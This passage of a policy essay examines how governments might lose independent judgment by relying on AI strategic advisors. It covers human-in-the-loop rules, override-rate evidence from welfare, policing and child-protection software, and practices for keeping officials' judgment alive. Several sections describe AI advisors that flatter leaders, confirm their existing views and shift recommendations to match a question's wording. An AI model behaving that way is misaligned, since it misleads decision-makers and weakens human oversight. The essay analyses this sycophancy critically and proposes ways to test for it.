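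But leaders differ from Schwardmann's participants in important ways. A president has often defended her position in public for years. She can also rephrase her question, as South Korean politicians in effect did with Gemini, and quote the answer she likes. The staff who choose and configure her AI advisor may not want to be responsible for one that disagrees with her. Selective adherence would further favor her existing position, since she could accept the agreeable answers and send the others back.

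Such a leader keeps her aims, but her confidence changes. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a foreign regime will collapse if she attacks. If an AI endorses her view 90 percent of the time when she is right and 80 percent of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 63 percent. If she mistakes it for an impartial analyst that is right 90 percent of the time whether or not she is, she will raise her estimate to 93 percent. A leader who would not attack at 63 percent might well do so at 93, and she would feel that the decision was entirely her own.

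A government that lets this happen should do worse against its rivals, since a flattered leader misjudges her opponents. But this pressure would work slowly, for the same reason that twenty disputes may not show which government has the better advice. An advisor that only agrees also gives its user no advantage for others to copy, so if most leaders use AI this way, the competitive argument is much weaker.

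### How to tell which is happening

The override rate, the measure people are most likely to use, can't distinguish a leader who defers to her AI from one whose AI flatters her, because both will rarely override it. To tell them apart, someone would have to record what each leader thought before she saw the advice.

Suppose a leader records her view on 100 yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and she is right 70 percent of the time, as in the earlier examples, they should disagree on 34. An AI that flatters her might disagree on only 5.

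| | AI disagrees with her first view | She changes course | She overrides the AI | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She defers under pressure from rivals | 34 | 34 | 0 | Falls, starting with junior drafters |
| She resists advice | 34 | 0 | 34 | Holds steady if agencies defend their posts |
| The AI confirms her views | 5 | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | Falls, starting with advisers who disagree |

The numbers are invented, and real leaders would fall between the rows. A leader with good reason to trust her advisor would also change course 34 times, so the changes alone don't show that she has stopped thinking. Rarely disagreeing with the AI doesn't show it either, because a leader with excellent judgment would rarely disagree with an excellent AI. An official could test the system for flattery by asking it the same question twice, once as worded by a supporter of the freeze and once as worded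 by an opponent, and seeing whether the recommendation shifts to match the wording.

Staff numbers need the most careful interpretation. The American staff cuts since 2025 fit the table's last row, but no public evidence links them to AI. Staff cuts would count as evidence only if they came after an AI advisor was introduced and affected the work it had taken over.

If rivalry drives deference, we would expect ministries to stop checking AI advice first in areas where an opponent can act sooner, such as cyber defence and sanctions, and soon after they learn that the opponent has stopped checking. If the cause is convenience, they would stop first on dull subjects with no opponent, such as fishing quotas.

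No government publishes these figures. The few public episodes involving leaders themselves look more like confirmation than deference. Trump asked Grok a question that already contained his option, and Lee posted an answer that supported what he had done. These cases may be unrepresentative, because leaders have reason to publicise answers that suit them. Their staffs, who have fewer preferences of their own to impose and more papers to finish, could be deferring on everything the leader doesn't care about. An override rate for the whole government would average the leader's decisions with the staff's, so an auditor would need to count the president's 30 subjects separately from the other 470.

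## Do rules requiring a human decision prevent rubber-stamping?

If rivalry tempts governments to stop checking their AI advisors, one remedy is to keep a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Such a rule can stop a system from acting alone. But an official can comply with most existing rules by signing a memo unread, and few of those rules cover strategic advice.

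### What the rules cover

The best-known rule concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported.

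The statement isn't a treaty and sets up no inspections. It also covers only the last step, so a president could comply while merely endorsing an AI's conclusions, as Erskine and Miller warned.

Donald Trump and Xi went further, at least on paper, when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Report, *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations*, 2026). The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" in a decision is a weaker condition than controlling it. Taken literally, Bessent's wording even has the AI making the decision while a human takes some part.

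TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, and that they have not yet agreed on which operations count as major. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

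A vague statement may still be worth having. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements about AI and nuclear weapons may now be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

American military policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, and it does not cover systems that only recommend policies, because they are not weapons. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Congress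 has passed neither, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rule. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

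Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each checker would miss one false match in five, two checkers working independently will both miss one in 25, but they will still miss one in five if the second just follows the first.

None of this would apply to most AI strategic advisors. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion would not cover a finance ministry's chatbot if staff also used it for the budget, but the chatbot would be high-risk only if the Act listed its use. The list covers areas such as hiring, policing, border control and welfare benefits, but not advising a minister on sanctions or a budget. The high-risk duties haven't started either, because amendments that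 took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The newest principle comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was mainly worried about AI that builds its own successors. In the letter behind his warning, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a compact in 2027 that would secure human control "at every level" of AI development (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

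Burnham's proposal is therefore about how companies develop AI, and barely covers how a cabinet uses AI advice. But one of the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* would be a demanding test if ministers applied it to themselves. It requires that AI do what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A minister who signs the AI's paper unread would fail this test because, although she has the power to step in, she can't tell when the AI is going wrong.

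### Ben Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring a human decision can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies from various countries. Some ban decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials be free to override it, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". All of them rely on people to correct the algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues from earlier experiments and field studies that people mostly can't do this reliably.

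He also argues that a government wanting to use a doubtful system can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. If that person can't catch the system's errors, the rule makes the system easier to adopt without making it safer. It also gives officials and suppliers someone to blame when the system fails, much like the approver in Madeleine Clare Elish's moral crumple zone.

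In 2016, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a judge's use of a commercial risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who couldn't examine how the company had calculated it. One of the court's reasons was that the judge remained free to disagree with the score. Similarly, in the sanctions example, a parliamentary committee might ask how often the ministry's advisor wrongly accuses a bank. If the ministry replies that the minister personally approves every freeze, the committee may move on without learning the error rate.

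Green proposes that before using an algorithm for a particular decision, an agency should have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. A foreign ministry could hardly publish tests of its strategic advisor, though it could show them to a legislative committee that handles secrets.

A fair reply to Green is that without a rule requiring a human decision, some governments would let the machine act alone, and then even someone like Stanislav Petrov would have no chance to doubt a false alarm. It is plausible that human-oversight rules reassure people and so lead governments to adopt bad systems, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The evidence for it is much weaker than Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly.

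Lauren Kahn, who helped run the aircraft experiments, also thinks that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. But in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she worries as much about people interfering with good machines. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle better and a correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. Kahn thinks armed forces could manage AI well because they can test systems and train everyone who uses them.

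Her example works because the navy has seen many launches and knows what a good one looks like. A government has no such record for decisions about war or sanctions, so it has much less reason to tell a minister not to intervene.

### What officials did with their power to override

Public services offer some evidence of how often officials overrule software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk asked 24 questions and the software picked the profile. The clerk could change it and formally made the final decision. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases.

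That rate is too low to reflect careful checking. If clerks had caught even half of the wrong profiles and never changed a right one, the software would have been wrong only about 1.2 percent of the time, which would be extraordinary for a short questionnaire about people's working lives. Observers have blamed a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Clerks may have resisted in ways the rate doesn't count, such as recording an answer differently to get the profile they wanted. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because of how the government had set the rules on personal data, not because of rubber-stamping.

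Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports a violent partner is to be abused again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which guides how much protection the woman gets. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the software's level in about 95 percent of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it, so the figure doesn't measure how often they thought it was too high.

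The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that officers should have overridden those ratings. Killings are rare and most women in the system have low ratings, so even a good tool would rate some future victims as low-risk. To judge whether an officer should have overridden a rating, an auditor would need to know what the officer could have seen at the time.

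The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports the county should investigate, and software scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default unless a supervisor agrees not to. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs and show workers some wrong scores.

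Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), worked out what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the software, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

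A later study of the same hotline, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), found that workers also reduced a racial disparity. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20 percent. With the workers' decisions, it was 9 percent. The results on accuracy were more mixed, so the study doesn't show that the workers' decisions were better in every respect.

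De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores, which an override rate doesn't show. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets ten wrong. Two offices, both complying with a rule that a human must decide, each override it five times. The first office catches four of the mistakes and rejects one correct answer, leaving seven mistakes. The second picks its five overrides at random and ends up with about 14 mistakes on average, more than the ten it would have made by approving everything.

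### Information, time and permission

The Allegheny workers had an advantage because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, including much of the data that the software had misread. In Poland, the clerk's main source was the same short interview that went into the software. Spanish officers met the woman and so had information that the questionnaire left out, but overrides were still uncommon.

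The call workers also had time to put a case together, whereas Polish clerks were hurrying through a queue. Call workers could routinely ask a supervisor to override the score, while some Polish clerks feared how their superiors would react if they disagreed with it. Needing a supervisor's approval doesn't seem to have stopped Allegheny's workers from overriding the score, which suggests that what matters is whether staff expect to get it.

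The three agencies are in different countries and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which advantage mattered most. The Allegheny mistakes were wrong inputs, which people with the records could notice more easily than a missing option or a poor ranking of aims. The county's workers had also learned their job before the software arrived.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, list much the same conditions and add that a person in the loop needs incentives to contest the system's output. They caution that evidence of how often people hand over consequential decisions to AI is still limited.

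In a government, the same person seldom has the information, the time and the permission to reject an AI advisor's recommendation. A sanctions analyst may have the payment records and a free afternoon to check them, but may not dare to contradict the approved advisor. The minister can reject any recommendation, but has only a one-page summary and ten minutes. A rule that requires the minister's signature therefore gives the job of checking to the person who is most free to disagree but has the least information. The rule would do more good if it required the analyst's independent view to reach the minister along with the recommendation.

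Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the right conditions for human oversight, since it covers competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention time or an independent source of information, though a generous reading of the "support" it requires might include both.

### Keeping the prompts

A government that can't guarantee careful checking can at least keep a record of what happened. On October 28, 2026, after reports of Trump's evening with Grok, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to him that anything he or his staff type into a chatbot as part of their official duties belongs to the United States, as do the chatbot's answers (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They relied on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers documents that the president and his advisers create or receive in carrying out those duties.

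Along with the conversations themselves, Raskin and Garcia requested information on whether the White House keeps records of chats on commercial platforms, whether suppliers can retain those chats or train their models on them, and how the White House logs and audits staff use, according to MeriTalk. They wanted a closed-door briefing by November 11. Under existing National Archives guidance, other agencies should keep AI results as records if they rely on them to make decisions, FedScoop reports.

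Prompts could show whether the idea of capturing Maduro came from Trump, as TIME's account suggests, or from the chatbot. The chatbot's exact answer matters too, because a company can change its model at any time, and an investigator who typed in the same question a year later might get a different reply. According to the letter, Elon Musk had Grok adjusted to stop it giving "politically correct" answers.

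The White House has not given a full public reply. According to The Korea Times, an official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. This assurance is weaker because the administration has argued since April that the law, the Presidential Records Act, is unconstitutional. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) explains that the administration makes this argument partly on the grounds that keeping so many records is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking frankly.

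A federal judge rejected that argument in May. According to DRG News (2026), his order told the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, but not the president himself, to comply fully with the Act. It also barred them from using disappearing messages for official business unless they copied in an official account. The administration appealed, and on October 16 the appeal judges pressed its lawyer on where a president's power over his papers would end, according to *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026).

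In November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, told Democratic committee leaders that no official had to obey their demands to preserve documents, because the Democrats did not yet chair the committees. CNN's *Democrats send letters to dozens of Trump officials and allies* (2026) reports this as a response to a wider set of letters and does not mention the chatbot request. If the Act is valid, officials must keep the records whether or not a member of Congress asks. There is no public sign that the November 11 briefing took place. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) says Democrats gain the power to subpoena documents on January 3, 2027.

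Even a complete log of prompts would come too late to stop a president from approving bad advice, and the public usually waits at least five years after a president leaves office to see such papers. Logs also can't show whether he read the answer or argued about it afterwards with someone in the room. They would mainly help a later inquiry, or the next administration, find out what the AI recommended and whether anyone questioned it. Leaders who expect that may check more carefully, but they may also ask their questions on a private phone, which could leave the chatbot's supplier with the only complete record.

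## Which practices could keep judgment alive inside government?

For ministers to hear an independent view alongside the AI's recommendation, officials have to keep forming their own views, and stay good at it, even when a fast and usually accurate advisor is available. No government seems to have published a test of any practice that helps officials do this, so the evidence comes from online experiments, clinics and armed forces.

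### Write your own view first

The easiest practice is for an official to write down her view before she opens the AI's memo. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a ready answer. Hospitals already use such steps, including checklists and required pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 online participants look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to revise it.

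When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time in the ordinary designs and 48 percent in the forcing ones. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time in the ordinary designs and 27 percent in the forcing ones, compared with 49 percent for people with no AI. Across all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy, apparently because people also rejected some good advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that answering first works better than a compulsory wait. People tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they resisted its errors best.

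A trial with doctors is a harder test for the practice of writing one's own assessment before consulting an AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up as a diagnostic partner. Doctors scored 85 percent when they consulted the AI first and 82 percent when they wrote their own assessment first, a gap that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by about 9 points. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75 percent, and the AI alone scored at least 87 percent. When the advisor is that much better, anything that makes people stick to their own answers can reduce accuracy.

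The trial also showed that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An official who pastes her view into the chat may therefore get the same view back, better worded. The AI should work from the file alone, and both answers should be final before anyone compares them.

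When officials write down their own view before seeing the AI's advice, they get practice, the minister gets a second piece of evidence, and the record can protect an official who disagrees. These reasons hold even if average decisions don't improve this year. The note should give a probability as well as a preferred option. In a small study reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. A reviewer can later check whether such confidence was justified only if it was written down as a number.

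Officials can also question the memo once they have read it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed worked less well, although participants found it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. In the bank case, officials could usefully ask what the memo assumes, such as that the payments are still going on.

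Another option is to give staff part of the problem without the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two most likely answers to hard questions helped people a lot when the AI was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. For example, a ministry could ask an analyst only whether the payments stopped in spring.

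Officials asked to write down their own first view will soon learn to keep it too vague to embarrass them ("serious concerns, options under review"), or will have a private chatbot write it. A manager would catch most of this by asking them to explain their notes in person for five minutes.

### Practise without the AI

Writing down their own view before consulting an AI helps staff little once they have lost the skill to form one. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions allow, after an analysis found more manual handling errors. But pilots in Casner's simulator study did worse at the thinking than at the hand-flying, and few practised either without automation. Guidance changes little unless someone makes time for the practice, which has to include thinking through problems without automation.

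The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation is a closer model for a ministry. The Navy had dropped it from officer training by the mid-2000s and brought it back about ten years later, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite positioning. A sextant reading may be off by a mile or more, while GPS is usually accurate to within metres. But a navigator whose star sight differs from the GPS by thirty miles knows that something is wrong. Likewise, a planner who forecasts less accurately than her AI can still notice a gross error if she has her own way of working out the answer.

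A foreign ministry could run such an exercise twice a year, giving forty analysts an old or invented case and two days to write an options paper without AI. The two exercises would take 160 working days a year in total, less than one full-time post. The case should be different each time and arrive without warning, because a predictable drill with a familiar scenario would only test whether analysts remember the previous answer.

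Exercises can also expose officials to errors more often. If an advisor is wrong in one memo in a hundred and an official reads twenty memos a month, she sees a mistake about once every five months. Airport X-ray software deals with a similar problem by inserting pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary bags and then telling the screener they were fake. A ministry could plant a false claim in one routine memo in twenty, or remove an obvious option from it, so that the official would see a planted error about once a month. Someone outside the team would have to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them before anyone signs.

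### The same automation under two doctrines

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems, but the two services taught their crews to treat them differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both can fire without human input while a person watches and can stop the system.

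Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot crews because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the crews' training consisted of "rote drills" instead of exercises in judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened the crews' trust in the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar contact, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment used to tell friend from foe could malfunction.

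In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the Patriot missile system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the target, and a person did. The crews satisfied a human-in-the-loop rule but still deferred to the system, because their doctrine and drills had rewarded speed. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

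The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can change how far people rely on similar machines, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. The USS Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after reporting that the plane was descending, when the system correctly showed it climbing. A handful of disasters can't establish which doctrine causes more of them, and the Army had a sound reason to favour speed against ballistic missiles.

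A ministry sets a doctrine too, even if it never writes one down. Staff are working in something like Patriot's default mode if the AI's course goes ahead unless someone objects, and are closer to the crews of Aegis if a named official must first argue for it. Drills also matter. West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public, which may be due to training or to selection. A ministry that rewards analysts only for clearing the most memos will teach them not to question the advice.

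### People who argue, and models that may not

Forcing and drills do little about an option that nobody has proposed. Advisers have always had power over which options leaders consider. The China and the World Program's *The Role of Advisors* (2025), a summary of research by Tyler Jost and others, notes that advisers filter information and frame choices, and that leaders design their decision processes partly to control this influence.

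In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a process called multiple advocacy. Officials who actually favour different options argue for them in front of the president. A neutral manager runs the debate and makes sure the weaker side has enough staff, information and time. The manager becomes more important with an AI advisor, because an analyst needs time to work out an alternative to the AI's options.

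Debate takes up senior people's time and can cause leaks. It also depends on a leader who will sit through it. Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey argued against escalation. He kept another dissenter, George Ball, whose regular objections let colleagues feel they had heard the other side.

After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small permanent department to argue against the prevailing assessment. The department still existed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel again. One failure doesn't make it useless, but people assigned to object will often object to correct assessments too, so their objections are weak evidence of error. Suppose one assessment in ten is wrong, and the department objects to 95 percent of the wrong ones and 90 percent of the right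 ones. An objection then raises the chance of error only from 10 to about 10.5 percent. If an analyst objects to 60 percent of the wrong assessments and 10 percent of the right ones, her objection raises it to 40 percent. A devil's advocate can still find useful arguments, but a busy minister will learn to skip them.

Running several AI models might seem a cheap substitute. In Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With *n* forecasters and an average correlation *r*, the number of truly independent forecasters they are worth is roughly

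*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Copies of one model add even less variety relative to their number. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts ten copies at about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Spiro's figure probably overstates the shared flaws. He measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two excellent forecasters who say 60 percent will both be 40 points too low if the event happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't, so their errors will be correlated even though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. The models Spiro tested are also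 old.

Models differ more when researchers ask them what a state should do. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o leaned away from escalation, while smaller models from Meta and Alibaba leaned towards it. Some of this variation may be noise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed a model's decision. A ministry should therefore run each model several times. If a model's answers differ between runs as often as they differ from another model's, the minister should treat the disagreement between the two models as chance.

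Different recommendations can also come from the same outlook. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models in geopolitical simulations mostly reasoned in stabilising, risk-averse ways and rarely in openly adversarial ones, which would make them poor stand-ins for a ruthless rival. The nuclear benchmark describes another simulation in which models leading opposing states never made concessions or withdrew under pressure. How cautious or aggressive a model is evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

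People also make mistakes when they consult several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. Three helped more than one, but five helped no more than three. When the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The study used simple models chosen to be equally accurate but often disagree, so a panel of commercial chatbots would probably offer less variety. A second model is more useful for finding options the first one missed than for adding weight to one side.

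### Posts, audits and a dependency index

These practices all fail if there is nobody left to train. Protecting junior analyst posts addresses that, but it is the most expensive practice. The invented ministry hires ten analysts a year, and half of them leave within ten years, so it has about 75 juniors at any time. If it hired only three a year, it would have about 22. At $150,000 each, the additional juniors cost about $8 million a year, and the ministry sees little return for a decade.

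A law can require an office to exist without protecting its staff. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an operational testing office, but the office still lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. Even a protected post can lose its purpose if the holder spends all day tidying the AI's drafts. The rule should therefore cover the work as well as the number of posts, for example by having junior staff write the first draft of one in five options papers. Šucha similarly argues for a deliberate boundary between tasks that AI may take over and judgment that it must never quietly replace.

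Audits address the fear of blame. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how an audit could detect both. In 1,300 assessments, clinicians recorded their own diagnosis of an image before seeing the AI's. They disagreed with the AI 499 times. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases, nearly always correctly, and rejected it in the other 104, reaching the right diagnosis in 33. An audit that only counted overrides would not show that some of them led to the right diagnosis.

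With the AI's help, the clinicians corrected 384 of their errors but abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In most of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, though the figures don't show why. Auditors should therefore also sample cases where the person and the AI agreed.

A decision to freeze a bank may never be shown to be right or wrong, unlike a diagnosis of an ear infection. For such cases, two outside reviewers could judge officials' reasons based on what was known at the time, without learning which plan the minister chose or how it turned out. The reviewers would need security clearance and perhaps a day per case. If managers use these audits to punish people, officials will stop overriding the AI, and the audits will show excellent results even though officials are no longer using their own judgment.

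Šucha, a former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also wants institutions to test regularly what their staff can do without AI. His dependency index is the gap between their assisted and unassisted scores. The gap can mislead on its own because it also grows when the AI improves. If assisted papers score 80 and unassisted ones 60, and a better model lifts the assisted score to 92, the index rises from 20 to 32 although nobody has lost any skill. A ministry should publish both scores and worry when the unassisted one falls.

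Markers could score papers from the twice-yearly exercises without knowing which team used AI. Small groups will reveal only large declines. If individual scores typically vary by 15 points, a ministry that tests ten analysts a year can reliably detect only a fall of about 13 points between two years. With forty analysts, it can detect a fall of about 7 points. The markers also need to have learned the work without AI, so they will be hard to replace when they retire.

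### What survives pressure

A crisis leaves no time for a full debate or anything else that takes days. Officials can still write down their own view before seeing the AI's advice, because that may take only minutes, and it probably still has some effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts working with an AI without time pressure gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.57 in their final answer and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Nobody runs an exercise during a crisis, but people still have the skill they gained from earlier exercises.

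Budget cuts do the most damage to protected posts, because cutting them saves the most money, and to exercises and the index, because cancelling them delays no briefings. The ten-minute note is less exposed because abolishing it would save little.

A leader who dislikes friction can end multiple advocacy by leaving the room. She can also refuse to write down her own view, and no rule can force her to think an issue through. But her staff can still write down their views, and most government decisions concern subjects on which she has no strong opinion. A career official could keep staff doing this for years without troubling her, unless she starts dismissing people who disagree. If a ministry could keep only two practices, the best choices would be written first views and unassisted exercises, because they need little money or attention from the leader.

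### The bank decision, from Monday to Friday

Suppose officials learn on Monday that a suspect bank will probably empty the accounts by Friday. Their ministry has an AI advisor and wants to use it without deferring to it.

| When | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Process manager, a career official with no stake in the outcome | Writes a neutral question and opens one file for everybody |
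| Monday, 9:30 | Minister | Takes ten minutes to write how much worse it is to freeze an innocent bank than to leave a guilty one alone, and what the ally's goodwill is worth to her |
| Monday, 10:00, to Tuesday, noon | Two analysts, separately | Each write one page with the chance of guilt, a preferred option and one fact that would change their mind. One gets documents from the country desk, not from AI search |
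| Same hours | AI operator | Runs the advisor on the file alone, once with a supporter's wording and once with an opponent's, and locks the answers |
| Tuesday, noon | Process manager | Opens everything at once and lists each disagreement and each option that only one paper contains |
| Tuesday, 1:00, to Wednesday, 5:00 | One analyst, a diplomat and a lawyer | The analyst rechecks the payment records, the diplomat calls the ally's regulator, and the lawyer tests the memo's main assumptions |
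| Thursday, 9:00 | Minister with all of them | Hears each option from someone who favours it, decides within 45 minutes and dictates her reasons, whether or not she follows the AI |
| Friday | Sanctions office | Carries out the decision |
| Six months later | Outside reviewers | Judge the reasons without knowing the result |

This takes about nine working days of staff time. For twenty major decisions a year, that comes to less than one full-time post.

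Suppose the minister writes on Monday that freezing an innocent bank is five times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone, so she needs to be more than 83 percent sure of guilt to freeze it. Guilt and innocence seem equally likely at the start. The AI is right 90 percent of the time, the two analysts are each right 70 percent of the time, and all the errors are independent. The AI concludes that the bank is guilty. If both analysts agree, the chance of guilt is 98 percent. If both think it innocent, the chance is 62 percent, and she should hold off. In this case they split, so their views cancel out, the chance of guilt is 90 percent, and she should freeze the bank.

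On Wednesday the regulator calls the diplomat back and says that the ally's police have been using the accounts as a trap. The minister thinks she would be five times as likely to hear this if the bank were innocent than if it were guilty. That lowers the odds of guilt from 9 to 1 down to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64 percent, and on Thursday she chooses to work with the police. These percentages are too precise if the analysts and the AI share some errors, but the call was still the step most likely to bring in new information.

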